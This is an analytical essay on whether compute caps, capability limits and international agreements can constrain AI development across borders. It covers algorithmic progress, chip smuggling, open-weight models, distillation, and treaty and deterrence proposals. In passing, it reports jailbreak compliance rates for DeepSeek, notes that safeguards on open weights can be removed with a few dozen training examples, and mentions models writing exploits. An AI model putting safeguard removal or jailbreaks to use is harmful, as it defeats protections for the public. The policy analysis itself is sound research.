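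The next year should be a better test of the controls. Huawei's foreign memory is running out, the rule of November 2026 makes it harder to rent chips abroad, and Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China. If the controls matter as much as McGuire thinks, Huawei's output should level off and Chinese models should fall further behind. Even then, other factors would contribute. American companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models, which could widen the gap without any controls, and they are trying to stop Chinese developers from copying their models. Ahmed already blames the expected slowdown on export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and software, and the crackdown on copying.

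## How fast does a cap on training compute stop limiting capability?

Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones partly by finding methods that need less compute. Such improvements also weaken a compute cap. If the compute needed for some ability falls by two-thirds each year, a cap that prevents it today will allow it within a few years, even if nobody smuggles chips or breaks the rule. Countries outside an agreement can speed this up by continuing to improve these methods.

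### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is improvement in model design, training methods and training data that lowers the compute needed to reach a given ability. Researchers usually state it as a yearly factor. At a factor of 3, an ability that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP to reach now will take 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year.

Researchers use the release dates, benchmark scores and estimated training compute of released models to infer the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a set score halved about every eight months, which is a factor of roughly 3 a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also gives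 about 3, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about 6.

A simpler approach is to choose a score, list the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does this for models from 2023 to 2025. Across the different scores, the compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average factor of 57. Aaron Scher, who wrote the post and also worked on MIRI's draft agreement, estimated a factor of 20 overall.

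Scher checked the result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it, using 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, about a tenth as much as the older model. In that time, the compute needed to match the older model fell from above the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft to below it.

Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, has also raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses that the rate is about 10 times a year once all training is counted.

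| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Mostly pre-training, 2023–2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |

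The first three ranges are 95% intervals and the last two are 80%. The range for Ho and colleagues comes from a later recalculation with newer data and is much wider than the one they first published.

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the gap arises because the estimates cover different things. Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, and their data stop in 2023, before developers began to get large gains from further training that teaches a model to reason at length. The later estimates include some of those gains but little of the compute used to produce them, because developers rarely publish it.

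The data are also thin. Scher estimated a factor of 2 a year from the line for one score and 30,000 from the line for another. A critic argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high average. When Scher removed them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection and agreed that a factor of 3 was too low, but still thought the method overstated progress because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks.

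Scher measured how fast developers catch up with an ability that some model already has. Catching up can be faster than developing a new ability, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's output and already knows that the goal is reachable. The catch-up rate therefore applies to abilities that existed before the cap began. If everyone obeys the cap, nobody will have a larger model to copy a new ability from, so developers will probably reach new abilities more slowly.

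*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to expect slower progress under a cap. Earlier work implied that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team trained small language models, changing one technique at a time, and could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, even after adding techniques that others had measured. Most of the remaining gain came from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. These were the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

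From these results, Epoch AI calculates a rate of only about 2.2 times a year at 10^23 FLOP. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so that figure depends on extrapolating five orders of magnitude. A developer working at a cap of 10^24 would also have most of the benefit of the Transformer, and would miss only future techniques that only help in larger runs. Ho adds that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

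### How long a cap lasts

Suppose an ability needs R FLOP today, the cap is C, and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year. The cap stops limiting that ability after

years = log(R / C) / log(g)

The table applies this to an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today and to one that needs 5 × 10^26, the size of Grok 4's training run. The last column uses 10^22 FLOP, because MIRI's draft lets anyone train below that level without approval.

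| Fall in compute per year | 10^26 ability fits under a 10^24 cap | 5 × 10^26 ability fits under a 10^24 cap | 10^26 ability fits under 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 5.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 10× | 2.0 years | 2.7 years | 4.0 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |

At the rate of 2.2 that Epoch AI derived from Gundlach and colleagues, the first figure would be nearly six years. Making the cap ten times lower adds only about two years at a rate of 3, one year at 10 and seven months at 60.

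Regulators can respond by lowering the cap as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends giving them the power to revise thresholds quickly. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

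The limit on unmonitored hardware would also have to fall to keep the same margin of safety. The draft's allowance of 16 unmonitored H100e would drop below a single H100 after about two and a half years if it fell threefold a year, or after about 14 months if it fell tenfold a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

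### How many chips an outsider would need

A country that has not joined the agreement can ignore the cap, so its training compute is limited by its own stock of chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and half of that is a reasonable rate for a real cluster. At that speed, 100,000 H100-equivalent chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China is more than six times that stock. A cluster of 16, which the agreement permits, would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

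A government willing to train for a whole year would need only about 6,300 H100e to reach 10^26 FLOP. Better methods then quickly reduce that number.

| Fall in compute per year | H100e needed today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6,300 | 2,100 | 700 | 230 |
| 10× | 6,300 | 630 | 63 | 6 |
| 60× | 6,300 | 110 | 2 | Less than 1 |

The rate in the last row is hard to believe over several years, because a single chip would then be enough to reach the ability. At a rate of 3, the number of chips needed falls to 16 in about five and a half years, and MIRI's draft leaves that many unmonitored.

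These figures probably overstate what an outsider can do. A country's chips usually belong to many owners who bought them for other work, and a large training run needs fast links between the chips, a great deal of power and engineers who have done it before. DeepSeek could not finish a training run on Huawei's chips even with Huawei's help. Developers also spend compute on experiments and failed runs before the final one. The figures also assume that the outsider learns each new method as soon as anyone does.

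Other omitted factors help the outsider. The outsider's stock of chips can grow while the cap stays fixed, and methods do not improve smoothly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Members of an agreement might get little warning of the next such change.

### More compute after training

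A cap on training compute does not count the compute used to run a finished model. Reasoning models use much more of it because they work through a problem at length before answering, which is called inference scaling. They were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Inference scaling partly explains Scher's fast rates. The newer Alibaba model needed less training than the older one but cost more to run, because it wrote far more text for each answer.

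Developers can trade training compute for inference compute, and vice versa. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more training compute cuts inference compute by roughly a factor of ten. A developer under a training cap could do the reverse, training a model with less compute and using more to run it. MIRI's draft caps further training of existing models but does not restrict methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged.

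Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a cluster that inspectors never visit could run one of these models.

How much this matters depends on the harm. Sixteen chips have limited output, so running many thousands of copies at once would require a large site, which inspectors would already be monitoring. But a single attack can cost very little. Scher cites an experiment in which language models wrote working software exploits for about $24 each.

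Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, which weakens any limit on the size of a single site.

### Staying ahead does not keep others below a line

Better methods help everyone, including those with the most chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects. The access effect is that a given ability gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a stronger model, so a developer that spends more stays ahead and will usually be the first to discover a dangerous ability.

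Chip controls can help a country protect its lead. If it can use 100 times as much compute as another country and both have the same methods, it keeps that advantage however fast the methods improve. While it leads, it can use its stronger models to study new dangers and build defences. Pilz and colleagues warn that this approach may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

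The argument gives much less support to a limit meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger. The country with a hundredth of the leader's compute still reaches that level, about four years after the leader if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, and about 13 months after if it falls by a factor of 60. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that the extent to which better methods weaken compute governance depends largely on whether relative or absolute capability matters.

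A cap also removes the advantage that the argument relies on, because the members with the most chips have agreed not to use them for large training runs. An outsider with far fewer chips can therefore overtake them. The members' only remaining advantages would be the models they had already trained and the ability to run many more copies.

The leaders' restraint would also slow the outsiders, at least for a while, because followers learn from leaders. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less to learn as the gap closes. If the leader's pause has lasted two years while compute doubled every six months, a follower that breaks out from the same distance behind needs less than six months to catch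 up. Gan chose the numbers to illustrate a scenario, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

### Why some proposals restrict research too

Researchers need compute to test ideas, so a cap might also slow the discovery of better methods and stay effective for longer. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecasts that investment in compute contributes to algorithmic progress. Small experiments can't fully replace large ones, because many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale.

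*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute behind 36 pre-training innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, based on the papers that introduced them. Limiting each research team to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. The experiments that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s at half speed could do in under an hour and a half.

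The 2025 study counts only experiments that succeeded and were published, so it understates how much compute the researchers used. It also leaves out later tests at larger scale. But researchers short of compute would probably use it more carefully. The compute used to develop innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and by 2028 a typical innovation might need about 1,000 H100s. A cap would then slow research more than it would have in the past, but the evidence so far does not suggest that a cap would stop it.

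Scher and colleagues therefore propose to restrict research as well. Their draft would ban work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify, while allowing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

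Research outside the agreement could slowly make a compute cap ineffective, even if it progressed more slowly than research has in the past. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. An ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would stay out of reach under a 10^24 FLOP cap for 20 years only if the compute needed halved no faster than once every three years. In the data that Ho and colleagues studied, it halved about every eight months. Outsiders who sustained a little over a fifth of that pace would make the cap ineffective within the 20 years.

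Outsiders may manage that, because any developer in the world can use a method once it is published. The approved list would stop members from using it in monitored runs, so non-parties and members who cheat would benefit. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not let inspectors into classified programmes. Secrecy would also come late, as with centrifuges, because the methods behind today's leading open-weight models are already public.

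Restrictions would still gain time if the countries outside the agreement had few skilled researchers. If the compute they needed for a given capability took twice as long to halve, the cap would limit them for twice as long. That advantage would shrink if AI systems could do the research, because these countries could then run copies of a model in place of the scientists they lack.

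## Can limits on what AI systems can do hold across borders?

A compute cap acts before a model exists, but a limit on what AI systems may do also has to work afterwards, when the model is a file that people can copy. A single developer outside the limit can supply everyone inside it by publishing one model, whereas a chip smuggler needs another chip for each new customer.

### One release is enough

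Rubber growers needed years to plant more trees, but another copy of a published model costs almost nothing. The supply elasticity η is therefore in effect unlimited, and the leakage formula, ηf / (ε + ηf), gives leakage of 100%. A limit among members can then hold back an ability only until someone outside publishes a model that has it.

A one-gigabit connection can copy a terabyte, about the size of the largest open-weight models, in a little over two hours, and the copying is hard to undo. Barnett points out that a government that trained a dangerous model and then deleted it could not prove to other governments that no copy survived. He considers the release of such a model almost impossible to reverse, and losing track of chips merely difficult to reverse.

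Chips still restrict how many copies of a model someone can run, but companies subject to a limit often already have the chips. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the American firm Cursor built its coding model on a Chinese open-weight model and could then sell it for much less than OpenAI and Anthropic charge.

### How far open models trail, and how well their safeguards work

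If outside developers publish what they build, a capability limit works only for about as long as their models lag behind the leading ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts that lag at about four months in general ability and, in a figure reported in October 2026, six to seven months in hacking. Ahmed adds a late-November comparison on the Artificial Analysis index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that gap comes from a recent change in the index's method that slightly hurt Chinese models.

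A model that lags behind the leading ones can still do harm. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before all users receive them, so an attacker can study a fix and work out the flaw while some users are still unprotected. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A limit that binds only the leading American laboratories would not restrict models like GLM 5.3, although a lag of six months gives defenders time to use the stronger models first.

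Safeguards also differ between countries' models. In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Those models are now more than a year old, and CAISI belongs to a department with a stake in the AI rivalry with China. China's 2023 rules on generative AI focus on the content of services offered to the public in China, so they give little protection to people who download the models abroad.

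The national difference matters most for models that a company hosts itself. Once a model's parameters are public, users can remove its safeguards, whichever country it came from. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove them within minutes. Some closed models have the same weakness because their makers let customers train them further, but a company can monitor its customers and close their accounts.

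Many governments have good reasons to want open models. Most countries cannot train a leading model, and only 30 host public cloud regions with the processors AI needs, according to research that Gomes cites. For the others, a free model that they can adapt to their own languages and run on their own machines is the cheapest way to avoid depending on foreign companies. If they joined an agreement banning such releases, they would give up something useful to reduce risks that may worry them less than they worry its sponsors.

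### Copying through answers

Keeping a model's parameters secret does not fully contain its abilities, because a developer can transfer some of them to another model by training it on the first model's answers. This is called distillation.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' output, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

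When *Nature* published their work on the R1 model in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied deliberately training on OpenAI's output, but said the web pages in their data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Ahmed reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Some Americans also credit them with more than copying. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, called Kimi K3 a genuinely capable model, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

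The accusers hold the account records, which outsiders cannot check, and they gain commercially from tighter rules on their competitors. Even if Anthropic's counts are exact, the number of exchanges does not measure how much ability passed from one model to the other. The two sides' claims are partly compatible, because a developer that opens no false accounts can still absorb a rival's answers from the open web.

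American companies have since made copying harder by hiding more of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026. These measures are reportedly affecting DeepSeek. But Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it lost access to chips, so a wider gap next year would not show that the defences had worked. Congress is also considering penalties. A bipartisan Senate bill from August 2026, which PolicySoup's *S. 5252 (119th) Legislative Design* tracks, aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed American models, but it has not left committee.

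Selling access to a restricted model also spreads some of its capabilities, because customers can train their own models on its outputs (distillation). If a rule allowed strong models but kept them on their makers' servers, their capabilities would still spread, though more slowly than under open release. The speed would depend on how well companies can identify their customers.

### What a law can reach abroad

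A country can regulate developers who never agreed to its rules if they want to serve its customers. The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based or trained the model. Most foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Supplying a model free of charge counts as placing it on the market if it is part of a commercial activity. Developers who publish their models under a free licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model carries systemic risk.

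California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the size of its training run, regardless of where it is based. The law counts making a model available for others to copy as deployment, so offering a free download qualifies. But its heaviest duties depend on revenue, so a foreign laboratory that gives its models away may face only the lighter ones. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state.

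All these laws work only if the developer has something to lose. A laboratory with no office, assets or paying customers in Europe can ignore a fine, and its model files may be on servers in several other countries. The Commission's guidelines partly close this gap. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU and a European firm builds a product on its model anyway, the firm takes on the developer's obligations. Individuals who run the model for private purposes are still not covered by the Act.

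The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change is significant, with a third of the original training compute as an indicative threshold. Gomes notes that removing safeguards takes almost no compute, so the most dangerous modifications fall far below any such threshold. The AI Act also has few provisions on models that a foreign company trains and never offers in Europe, and it exempts military uses.

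Blocking a service works better than blocking a file, but users still find ways round it. Italy's data-protection authority led OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools that disguise a user's location rose. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described are another way round a block, in this case the company's own, since it does not offer Claude in China.

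Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards services that nobody monitors. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. In a 2025 Gartner survey, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. This suggests that some employees evade bans, but it does not show that total use stayed the same. When a limit covers a dangerous ability, the people who evade it may matter more than its average effect on use, because a determined attacker is the most likely to evade it.

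### Do limits drive developers away?

Companies often warn that strict rules will make them leave. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept their headquarters in San Francisco after California's SB 53 took effect.

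Examples of delayed and withheld products are easier to find. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after the United States and Britain, following questions from the Irish data-protection regulator. Apple held back its AI features for European iPhones until the spring of 2025, blaming EU competition law. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its Llama models that handle images as well as text from the EU because the rules there were unpredictable, and it then excluded European companies and residents from the models' licence.

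Most of these disputes concerned privacy or competition law, and most ended within a year. Meta's case is the most instructive because the parameters were on the open internet and only a licence kept Europeans from using them. The licence probably deterred large firms with legal departments more than it deterred people with bad intentions.

Limits on hardware have moved AI work across borders much more clearly than rules on models have. Chip controls led some Chinese companies to train models in South-East Asian data centres. The start-up Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, while American restrictions on chips and on investment in Chinese AI were making China a difficult base. A hard ban on training would probably drive more work abroad than the reporting duties in Europe and California, since a laboratory can file reports and keep working but cannot continue its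 main business under a ban. There is therefore little evidence so far of how developers would respond to a strict capability limit.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the idea that a country must drop its safety rules to stay ahead. He argues that technological leads vanish too quickly to justify doing so, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He also argues that rules need not slow companies down. He says that investment flows towards regulated markets, that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and BYD, and that firms report clear governance speeds up their work. One review he cites found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness.

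The second argument, that investors prefer rules, is weaker for AI than for cars. American private investment in AI was about 23 times China's in 2025, and the United States has no federal law limiting advanced models. That does not prove that light regulation attracted the money, but it counts against the argument. Environmental rules also mostly change how a firm makes its product, whereas a capability limit forbids the product.

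If AI abilities spread within months, a country gains little by racing ahead without safeguards, as Abiri argues. But a country that restrains itself alone also gains only months before the same abilities arrive from elsewhere. His evidence supports safety rules that are worth having whatever other countries do, such as testing and security, much better than it supports a national ceiling on what AI can do.

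### Rivals as a reason to loosen

Outsiders can also weaken a limit by giving those inside it a reason to relax. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its models need, allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

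The last condition is easy to meet if the rival is an open-weight model. Users can remove all of that model's safeguards, so almost any protection on a hosted service would be stronger.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a similar clause, with a promise to acknowledge the risk publicly and push the American government to regulate. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy to separate the measures it would take alone from stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. It reasoned that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others continued.

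Whether this reasoning is sound depends on the harm. If a freely available model already gives criminals a hacking tool, a company that refuses to supply it protects few people. The reasoning is much less convincing for accidents and loss of control, because each additional powerful system brings its own chance of failure, however reckless rivals are.

Governments use the argument too. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded to Kimi K3 by saying that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, NDTV reported. Dario Amodei is willing to slow down as much as the American lead allows, but when Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, nobody had a clear answer. Without one, people can cite almost any Chinese release as a reason to wait, and "get ahead first" becomes a permanent objection to regulation.

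### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence, which they define as AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on advanced models, those trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would stop companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning covered models and from deploying unreleased ones.

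As this account describes it, the pause proposed by Casar and Sanders would end when a new American cabinet department was ready, whatever other countries did. Fully staffing that department could easily take longer than the seven or eight months by which American models lead. In Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026), a statement from a Washington think tank that usually opposes strict technology regulation, says the ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks.

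*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says the United States would respond to development abroad through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The bill would also require the new department to work with the State Department on a worldwide ban. None of these measures would directly bind a foreign laboratory. President Trump told the United Nations that week that his government would "only encourage superintelligence".

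Inside the United States, the bill reaches further than the European and state laws. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would require authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models. This would presumably cover a foreign company that offered one to Americans. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill would also forbid people to possess, fund or deploy any system with one of six "precursor" traits. One trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns hacking into computers. The sponsors said that current models can do both.

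The bill's ban on possession would partly make up for the government's lack of power over foreign developers. An American company that built its product on a Chinese open-weight model with one of those traits could face penalties even if the Chinese developer never did. The penalties, up to 20 years in prison, apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Companies would probably obey, but individuals would be much harder to police because officials would have to find a file on a private computer.

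The bill remains in committee. Casar now wants the new Congress to start with a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI, which he thinks some Republicans might support. The narrower ban would face the same difficulty abroad, because a foreign lab could automate its research and publish the resulting model for Americans to download.

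## How would proposed AI agreements treat countries that refuse to join?

A national ban cannot stop a laboratory abroad, so several researchers have designed international agreements that would also put pressure on countries that don't join. One design starts with the United States and China, another starts without either, and a third relies on the few countries that make advanced chips. Some strategists also expect great powers to restrain one another without an agreement, by threatening to sabotage AI projects they fear.

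### A coalition led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues build their draft around the two leading AI powers because they think neither could usefully stop alone. They estimate that a halt by the United States alone might gain about six months, and that a joint halt without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

The six-month figure is still fairly accurate, since most measurements in 2026 put China's lag at about seven or eight months. But it covers only the time a rival needs to match current American models, and nobody knows how far those are from superintelligence. The delay could also be longer, because followers lose a source of ideas when the leader stops. The two-year figure is less reliable. It comes from comparing models by country, and a coalition that cut off chips to the rest of the world would probably lengthen the delay.

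Under the draft, only members could own or operate chips and factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and members would stop selling them to non-members. In a later post about non-members, MIRI adds restrictions on raw materials for the AI supply chain and bans on importing non-members' AI services. The import bans would protect firms in member countries, which might otherwise lose business to rivals with no safety costs and lobby their governments to stay out of the agreement.

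In return, members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for approved purposes. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share the cost of monitoring.

The draft also requires members to stop their people and companies from helping with banned research anywhere. They could not fund, host, teach or publish it, or supply chips for it. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Every member involved would have to stop its part of the work. MIRI wants researchers who move to a non-member country to continue such work to risk arrest, and proposes paying for safer jobs so that fewer of them leave. The people critical to building leading models probably number in the hundreds, so a few departures could help a non-member a great deal.

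If trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council failed, a member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions. It could hack a dangerous project, seize its chips or bomb its hardware, whether or not the host country had joined. The member would need credible evidence, and its action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The member would also have to announce publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not annex territory.

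Because the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, a non-member's training run could be grounds for action even if it were only a quarter the size of DeepSeek-R1's. The only barrier to such action would be the requirement that it be proportionate.

Most members would have little say over these rules. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could amend the agreement by consensus and would not have to accept other members' suggestions. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or destroy its large chip clusters during that time. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving.

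MIRI concedes that a halt without global coverage cannot fully remove the risk. Partial membership could even raise some dangers, because the most careful countries would slow down while the reckless ones continued. MIRI still thinks a partial coalition is worthwhile if it controls the chip supply, because projects outside the coalition would be slower and easier to detect.

### An agreement without the superpowers

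Another group of researchers proposes that middle powers, which have some economic weight but too little computing to compete for the lead, try to stop the AI race themselves. The researchers argue that if the race continues, these countries may have to ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their independence after it wins.

One proposed agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Members would then block exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services.

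One proposed agreement would define red lines in AI research and set in advance the penalty for crossing each one. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. All members would impose them together, so outsiders would know what to expect and any retaliation would fall on the whole group. In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

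The designers hope that as the group grew, each superpower would see that it could badly damage the other by joining, and that the last one outside would eventually face isolation. The group's strongest leverage would come from the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which could slow both superpowers by withholding chips, memory or chipmaking machines. But a group could pass the 20% membership tests without any of these countries.

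### Chips for certified countries

Belfield proposes a milder plan, with no military action and no outright ban on large training runs. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set safety rules and check whether each country followed them. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that passed. A country that failed could change its practices and ask again.

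The agreement needs active support only from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects them to cooperate because none would want a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, to undercut its own rules. He also argues that countries cannot rely on stockpiled chips, because newer generations soon make them uncompetitive.

That argument is good if the aim is to keep a country from competing with the leaders. It is weaker for a cap, because a country can still exceed a fixed limit with old chips. In 2024, Belfield also considered smuggling small and insignificant, which is hard to maintain after the estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The conditional offer at the centre of his plan only works if suppliers refuse to sell to countries that reject the conditions, but the US government has since approved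 sales of almost 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies without making the sales depend on how China regulates AI.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a restraint that would not require any country to sign an agreement. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A great power that feared for its survival if a rival built superintelligence first would try to stop the rival's project. It could hack the data centres or, more drastically, bomb the computing and power facilities (Delaney, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*). If every great power expected this response, none would start such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks.

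Sabotage can delay a training run, but in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that it would stop improvements in methods and chips, which also drive AI progress. Better methods would also let dangerous projects use fewer chips, making them harder to find. If developers learned to protect their sites against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable.

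Another weakness of the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack everyone can see, while a saboteur would have to act before its rival succeeded, relying on intelligence about how close the rival was. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could easily disagree about who was ahead. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make them quicker to attack in a crisis.

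| Approach | Who has to act first | What a country outside loses | Last resort | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition led by the US and China | The two superpowers | Chips, chipmaking equipment, AI sales to members | Hacking, seizure or airstrikes | Both take the danger seriously and can check each other |
| Middle powers | Countries with 20% of world GDP and population | AI trade with members, then all trade | Self-defence | Superpowers fear isolation more than losing the race |
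| Secure Chips Agreement | Countries that make advanced chips | New top-end chips in quantity | Withholding chips | Suppliers stay few and united, and little leaks |
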